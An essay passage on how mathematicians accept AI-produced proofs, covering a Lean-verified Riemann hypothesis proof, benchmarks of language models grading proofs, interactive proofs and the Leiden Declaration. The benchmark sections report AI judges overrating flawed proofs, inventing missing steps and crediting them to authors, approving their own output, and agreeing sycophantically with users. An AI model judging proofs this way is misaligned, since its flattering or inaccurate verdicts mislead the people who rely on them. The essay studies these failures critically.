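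But the same is true of a formal proof. Each step follows a fixed rule, so a patient person could in principle check it by hand without understanding the theorem. In practice no one person could finish, because the exported proof has about 61.6 billion characters and would take 117 years to read at 1,000 characters a minute without a break. But nobody has read the whole original proof of the classification of finite simple groups either. If being checkable in principle is enough for that proof, it should be enough for Alpöge's.

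De Toffoli and Duede could answer that anyone who checks the proof by computer is trusting the computer. That trust makes that person's evidence partly empirical, as Thomas Tymoczko pointed out about the four-colour theorem, but it is still not testimony from Alpöge or a referee that the proof works.

Mathematicians may also come to understand the archive, and it is unclear what that would mean for its status as a proof. If "intelligible" means that somebody *has* understood the argument, the files could become a proof years after Alpöge released them, without anyone changing a line. If it means that somebody *could* understand it, the files may have been a proof from the start. Definitions of proof that require expert agreement have the same problem.

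The argument is more convincing as a claim about what mathematicians want. William Thurston argued in his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics* that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding. He thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's computer calculation reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and had little to do with doubts about the theorem.

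In the 1970s Thurston proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and other mathematicians soon left the subject. He blamed this partly on his write-ups, which were hard to learn from. He had mostly given answers to people who wanted to understand foliations for themselves. Number theorists could lose interest in parts of their subject for similar reasons, even if every AI proof is correct.

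Thurston distinguished between knowing that a theorem is true and understanding its proof. His view therefore gives no reason to deny that Alpöge's archive is a proof, only a reason to think that it leaves much of the important work undone. Hales, by contrast, writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilization. The Lean proof already gives someone with his priorities most of what they want.

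Thurston also believed that mathematics is reliable mainly because mathematicians think critically about ideas, and much less because they check formal arguments. That was a fair description in 1994, but it does not fit the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which people became confident in before they understood its ideas. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had thought machine verification could never produce such confidence. Fukui concludes that they were right that acceptance is social, but wrong about what the social process would involve. In November 2026, it involved writing the formal statement and checking the proof checkers.

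### Explanation as a separate task

Brian Conrad, a number theorist, told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a number theorist's blog post that quotes the remark, disagrees and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. In the past a proof could exist only if its author understood it, but the two are now "clearly two different things". Persiflage borrows Daniel Litt's image of a library that contains every possible book. Alpöge found the book with the proof in it and took it off the shelf, and everyone can now try to read it. (In a footnote, Persiflage accepts a reader's criticism that this wording gives Alpöge too little credit.)

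Another reader pointed out that mathematicians accepted the classification of finite simple groups although nobody understands all of it. The comparison only partly helps Persiflage, because each part of the classification had an author who understood it, whereas some parts of Alpöge's proof may have had no human reader.

Because a machine has already certified the proof, someone who spends a year trying to understand the main estimate knows that it is true and that the year will not end with the discovery of a fatal gap. People who studied Shinichi Mochizuki's papers on the abc conjecture had no such assurance, and many experts decided not to risk the time.

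The disadvantage is that nobody has to explain the proof. Mathematicians have traditionally earned most of the credit for proving a theorem first, and that credit is no longer available here. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao argued that mathematical culture should put less emphasis on producing proofs and more on digesting them, which includes finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof". If mathematicians don't make this change, the explanation could take a long time.

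### What each party means by "accepted"

Some of the disagreement about whether mathematicians have accepted the proof comes from different uses of the word:

| Who | What they require | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean and Mathlib communities | A correct formal statement and a valid proof of it | Met on 21 November |
| Clay Mathematics Institute | Publication, a two-year wait, and general acceptance that comes from understanding | Not met |
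| De Toffoli and Duede | An argument that mathematicians can understand and share | Not met for the main estimate |
| Fukui | For acceptance in the fuller sense, mathematicians who have read and absorbed the argument | Not met |

Nobody has polled number theorists, but their public reactions suggest that most already accept the Riemann hypothesis as proved, in the ordinary sense of "accept". Even the Clay Mathematics Institute, in its December statement, did not question whether the proof was correct.

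Mathematicians can also build on it straight away, because many published theorems assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis. One of them concerns the Miller–Rabin test for primes, in which passing fifty rounds with random bases is excellent evidence that a number is prime, but not a proof. Gary Miller's original 1976 version used no random choices. Eric Bach later showed that, if the generalized hypothesis is true, it is enough to try every base up to 2(ln n)². For a 1,000-digit number, that is at most about 10.6 million bases. Given Alpöge's theorem, a number that passes them all is certainly prime, and a reader who repeats the calculation does not have to trust anyone's choice of bases. Mathematicians have had a slower test that needs no such assumption since 2002, so the theorem does not change which numbers they can prove prime. But anyone who uses Miller's version as a proof now relies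 on an argument that no person fully understands.

In current practice, therefore, mathematicians do not always wait for experts to read a proof before accepting it. The certification did depend on experts reading the statement, and specialists had vetted Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis long before Alpöge's proof existed. Certification was also unusually easy in this case, because the statement was short and the problem was so famous that dozens of people ran the checks within a day. A proof of the Hodge conjecture, whose formal statement needs more than 10,000 lines of new code, would take experts much longer to certify.

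Without a formal proof, expert readers are still necessary. On the day Alpöge released his archive, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo claims to prove the same hypothesis by a different argument. Masullo's draft was written for people to read, so it is closer to what De Toffoli and Duede ask for. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Persiflage doubts the draft but does not take such reports at face value, because AI systems often treat easily fixed errors as serious. The certification of Alpöge's proof shows that Masullo's conclusion is true, but only someone who can follow Masullo's argument can tell whether it works.

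Formalization can also reveal an error in a proof that no expert is willing to read. In 2026, Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a long paper to a number theory journal. It claimed that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer declined to look for a mistake, because such proofs almost always contain one and it is hard to find, and suggested formalizing the argument in Lean. Fukui spent months doing this with AI agents. Lean accepted one reduction after another, but at the last step he had to state separately a claim he had passed over in the manuscript, and he saw that he had never proved it.

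## What AI systems can verify, and how far their word can be trusted

Fukui spent months formalizing his paper. Someone in his position can get an opinion much faster by asking an AI chatbot whether the proof is correct. How far that opinion can be trusted depends on how the system reached it.

### Three ways an AI system can come to call a theorem true

An AI system that states that a theorem is true may have done one of three things:

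- repeated what its training text says;
- read an informal proof and judged it;
- run a formal checker, such as Lean, and reported the result.

A language model will answer that Fermat's Last Theorem is true because it learned from thousands of books and articles that include this claim. A user who believes the answer is relying on testimony. The people who wrote those texts were mostly relying on number theorists, and the model adds another step between those experts and the user. She can infer from the answer that many writers regarded the theorem as proved when the model's developer collected the training text, but not that the model has checked anything or that nothing has changed since.

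A model whose training text ends in early November 2026 would answer that the Riemann hypothesis is open, unless it searched the web. A model trained only on texts from 1985 would have answered that mathematicians had classified the finite simple groups, although the quasithin case still had no complete proof. Models also sometimes cite papers that do not exist, so the user should ask for a source and open it.

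A model's verdict on an informal proof is more like a referee's opinion. It is good evidence only if the model is usually right about proofs of that kind. The verdict may also partly repeat claims from the model's training data. A present-day model given Wiles's manuscript of June 1993 might accept the faulty step because it has learned that the theorem is true.

If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. But a user who only reads in a chat that Lean accepted it is relying on the model's report. She can instead ask for the files and run the check herself, though she still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

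### How well language models judge informal proofs

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, collected 888 proofs that AI models had written for problems ranging from undergraduate exercises to doctoral qualifying exams. Experts with PhD-level training read each proof to the end and decided whether it was valid. Ten models then judged the same proofs, and the table gives the results for five of these models. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, assuming that half of the proofs are valid.

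| Model | Valid proofs it accepted | Invalid proofs it rejected | Chance that an accepted proof is valid | Chance that a rejected proof is invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 75% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 66% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 65% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 61% | 91% |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted most of the invalid proofs too, so its approval means little, but its objections deserve attention. A proof that a model accepts is less likely to be valid when most proofs of its kind are wrong, as with amateur proofs of famous conjectures. If one in ten is valid, a proof that GPT-5.5 accepts has only about a 25% chance of being valid.

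These figures probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which another AI judge had changed its verdict from one attempt to the next. The models are also improving quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 accepted 35% of invalid proofs and rejected 33% of valid ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 27% and rejected 21%. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since the test, and these may well do better.

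But a model that writes better proofs is not necessarily a better judge of them. On the undergraduate problems, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59 for its own proofs and the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 20.5, yet the two were about equally good at judging proofs. A correct verdict can also come with a bad explanation. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but its reasons matched the experts' for only 55.1%.

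Judging a proof is easier with a correct solution to compare it against. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave five models 200 proofs of Olympiad-style problems, each with a reference solution. The best four agreed with human graders on 84% to 88% of pass-or-fail decisions. The graders failed 71.5% of the proofs, so a judge that failed every proof would have agreed with them that often.

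*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that models grade proofs less reliably without a reference solution and marking scheme. The researchers planted errors in solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had experts grade the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. On an agreement scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), two experts scored 0.76. The models scored below 0.70 when they had a reference solution and a marking scheme, and at most 0.53 when they had neither. A referee of a new theorem has no reference solution, so the lower figure is more relevant to research, though research papers differ from Olympiad problems in many other ways.

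Most of these models overrate the proofs they grade. For *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading more than 1,300 AI-written proofs of university-level problems. They passed 67.7% of the proofs, while the most lenient AI judge, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2%. The paper cites several 2025 studies in which AI judges also overrated Olympiad proofs.

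An AI judge's leniency may be hard to notice if the proofs are mostly good. In the graph theory test *GTBench* (2026), an AI judge passed 82% of GPT-5's proofs and human experts passed 81%. For a weaker model, Mistral Large 3, the AI judge passed 27% and the humans only 12%.

### How a wrong step gets through

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on three collections of Olympiad proofs and examined their mistakes. Each model's score, the average of its accuracy on correct and on incorrect proofs, fell between 76.6% and 87.7%. When a model accepted a flawed proof, it had often either repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it, or invented the missing argument itself and credited it to the proof's author.

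*LogicGraph* (2026) gives a simple example of the second mistake. A solution derived "Controlled" from "Operational" and "Dispensers" but left out the rule that connects them. A formal verifier rejected the step, while the AI judges accepted it. Human readers fill gaps too, but a good referee notices when she does and asks whether the gap was routine.

The wording of the prompt also affects how well models check proofs. Naik and colleagues found that one set of strict, step-by-step instructions made models reject many correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 27.3%. Another prompt made use of models' habit of filling gaps by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

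With twelve prompts combined, one small model found nearly all of the 140 errors in a test set, while with the strictest prompt alone it found 108. But some of these prompts also made the model reject more than a third of correct proofs. Two users who prompt the same model differently can therefore get opposite verdicts on the same proof.

### When an AI's word that a proof is correct deserves belief

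Alvin Goldman thought track records were a novice's best guide to which expert to trust. An AI model's record is easier to establish than a person's, because researchers can give it hundreds of proofs they already know to be valid or flawed. But the record is only evidence of how well the model judges similar proofs. The studies above used exercises and competition problems, whose solutions are short and use known methods. They don't show how often a model is right about a 70-page research paper that introduces new ideas.

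A user can run a small test herself by planting an error in a proof she knows is correct, or by asking the model to prove a false statement. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of the second kind, in which a model scores higher for saying the statement is false than for stopping short of saying so.

An AI judge is also less reliable if it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the proof. A model that judges its own proof is likely to miss an error it made while writing it. Ospanov and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write artificial flawed proofs, but left that model out of their tests because earlier research had found that models tend to approve their own output.

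Using models from different companies to check a proof helps, but the models tend to make the same mistakes. Grayzel had three such models judge 1,000 proofs, of which human graders had failed 659. His published scores imply that the models wrongly passed about 63, 120 and 183 of those 659. If their mistakes had been independent, only about 3 of the flawed proofs would have passed all three models. About 45 did, so the human graders had failed roughly one in seven of the proofs that all three models passed.

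Part of the overlap is probably due to borderline proofs, on which the human graders could also have disagreed. Still, the models seem to share blind spots, as referees sometimes do, so approvals from three AI models are much weaker evidence than three independent approvals.

AI companies also advertise their products with mathematical results, so they have a reason to publish successes and not failures. A chatbot may also tend to agree with its user, which Ospanov and colleagues list, under the name sycophancy, among the known weaknesses of AI judges. An author who asks "Is my proof correct?" should therefore give a yes less weight. It is probably better to present the proof as somebody else's and ask where it goes wrong.

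These concerns matter less if the AI system supplies something other people can check. If it claims that 30,031 is not prime, it can give the factors 59 and 509, and anyone can multiply them. If it claims that a lemma is false, it can give a counterexample. For a whole theorem, it can give a formal proof.

OpenAI released ten mathematical results in August 2026. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a post on a technology company's blog, the files gave their review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents had reviewed them. That alone would be a weak reason to believe ten results in 249 pages. But the release also included Lean proofs and a list of the formal statements, so outsiders could run the proofs and compare the statements with the paper.

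Some mathematicians now wait for such a check before announcing a result. The blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) notes that Tristan Buckmaster held back a result about a variant of the Navier–Stokes equations because its Lean verification had not finished. It also says that people now use Lean as a "time-stamp" to claim a theorem before writing a readable account of it.

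On the evidence so far, a model's approval of an informal proof can be a good reason to read it, but is rarely enough to justify citing the theorem. A specific objection from the model is more useful, because a person can check whether it is right by looking at the step in question.

### Interactive proofs: how a weak checker can test a strong prover

Not every claim comes with evidence as easy to check as a number's factors. In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, introduced interactive proofs for such claims. In an interactive proof, a checker with limited computing power puts random questions to a prover who may be far more powerful and may be lying. A lying prover cannot reliably answer these questions.

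The standard example is a protocol by Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, with two lines at every point, but they are not isomorphic because the hexagon is in one piece.

A prover can show that two graphs *are* isomorphic by giving the relabelling. To show that they are *not*, the prover and the checker can do the following:

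1. The checker secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She shuffles its labels at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to tell her which graph she started from.
4. They repeat this with a new coin flip and a new shuffle each time.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the shuffled graph matches only one of them, so a sufficiently powerful prover always gives the right answer. With the hexagon and the triangles, the prover only has to check whether the graph is in one piece.

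Now suppose the prover is lying and the graphs are isomorphic, for example two hexagons with different labels. There are 60 ways to join six labelled points into a hexagon, and shuffling either graph produces each one with equal probability, so the graph the prover receives contains no information about the coin. However powerful the prover is, it can only guess, with a 1 in 2 chance of being right in each round. Its chance of passing all 20 rounds is 2⁻²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

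The checker only has to flip coins, keep the results secret from the prover, shuffle labels and compare answers, even if the graphs are so large that she couldn't tell them apart herself. If the prover is an AI system, she doesn't need to know its track record or its maker's interests.

But a record of the 20 rounds, like a record of the Miller–Rabin test, would not convince anybody else, because a reader would have to trust that the checker chose at random and didn't tell the prover her choices.

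Probabilistically checkable proofs, which computer scientists developed in the early 1990s, let a checker test a written proof by reading only a small, fixed number of randomly chosen characters, however long the proof is. The prover must first rewrite the proof in a longer format, which is possible for any formal proof. This is necessary because a random check of an ordinary formal proof would probably miss one false step among millions of correct ones, whereas the longer format spreads the effect of any error throughout the text. A correct proof always passes. If the statement has no proof of the permitted length, whatever the prover writes will fail each check at least half the time, so a lying prover has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 checks.

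Both methods require an exact formal statement, because the checker calculates her questions from it. She needs two specific graphs, or a specific formula and fixed rules of proof. She cannot calculate whether a competent reader would find an argument convincing, so neither method applies directly to an informal proof. If the formal statement does not match the theorem, both methods will confirm the wrong claim.

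A reader of the Computational Complexity post commented that Lean had made the central theorem about probabilistically checkable proofs obsolete, at least for proofs. Lean is more practical at present, and because it checks every step, it avoids the small risk of missing a false step that comes with sampling. But checking every step can take days for the largest proofs, so random checking could become more attractive if formal proofs keep growing.

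### More papers than experts can check

AI tools have made papers much quicker to write, but experts still need about as long as before to read them. ArXiv, the main website for preprints in mathematics, physics and computer science, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that it received 40,363 in September 2026, which led to almost 9,000 support requests.

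From 1 October 2026 arXiv capped each submitter at two new papers a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI and improves its own procedures. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv had warned by July that authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, risk a one-year suspension.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October. The cap affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers, so it cannot stop growth that comes from more people submitting. These figures cover every subject on the site, not just mathematics, and they don't show how many of the papers are wrong.

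Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the amount of science entering the record depend on how much time volunteer moderators have. Rejected papers also count towards an author's limit. The cap does hold back someone who uses AI well and has three good results in a month. But abolishing it would not give those results more expert readers, because moderators do not referee papers.

AI judges could therefore be useful as a first filter, and the cheapest one Grayzel tested cost about a sixth of a cent per proof. However, a journal that automatically rejected every paper GPT-5.5 marked invalid would lose about a fifth of its valid papers, if the model did as well on research papers as on Kong and colleagues' exercises. The journal could more safely have the model list possible errors, then ask the author or a referee to check each one. This would still create work, because some of the listed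 errors would not be real.

### What the Leiden Declaration asks of people who publish AI-made mathematics

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), dated 2 June, grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and it has more than 4,400 signatories. It warns that AI systems can produce plausible but unreliable arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs, and that this applies to formalizations as well as informal arguments. It asks mathematicians who use AI in their research to:

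- state which automated tools they used, in a separate section of the paper;
- give precise references, and provide formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate", to make refereeing easier;
- take full responsibility for the correctness of the arguments and citations;
- name only people as authors;
- look for the earlier work that an AI system drew on and credit it, or state that they could not do so satisfactorily.

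The declaration also urges mathematical organizations to insist on publication in peer-reviewed outlets, which press releases and blog posts may accompany but should not replace. It suggests that organizations might require a human description of the central arguments, formal verification or an outside review before submission. It asks companies that work with mathematicians to follow at least the same standards. It advises governments to consult experts instead of relying on press releases, because the industry has a commercial incentive to overstate what its products can do.

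Secrecy is part of the background to these requests. Jim Portegies, who convened the working group that wrote the declaration, says in Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* that people working on AI proofs often "retreat behind closed doors" because of commercial interest.

If human authors are responsible for correctness, readers have someone to hold to account. Hardwig argued that scientists have to trust each other's character, and a person who vouches for a bad proof can lose colleagues' trust. The requirement is harder to apply when nobody has understood the proof, because an author can then take responsibility for the formal statement and for running the checks, but hardly for the argument.

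profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, a mostly appreciative blog post, objects that the recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than its values. The demand for peer-reviewed publication is a good test of this. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis had no journal behind it, yet more people checked it than check most journal articles. For correctness alone, a journal would have added little. But Lean cannot tell whether an author has credited the right people or explained the argument, and the declaration counts attribution and understanding among the values of mathematics too.
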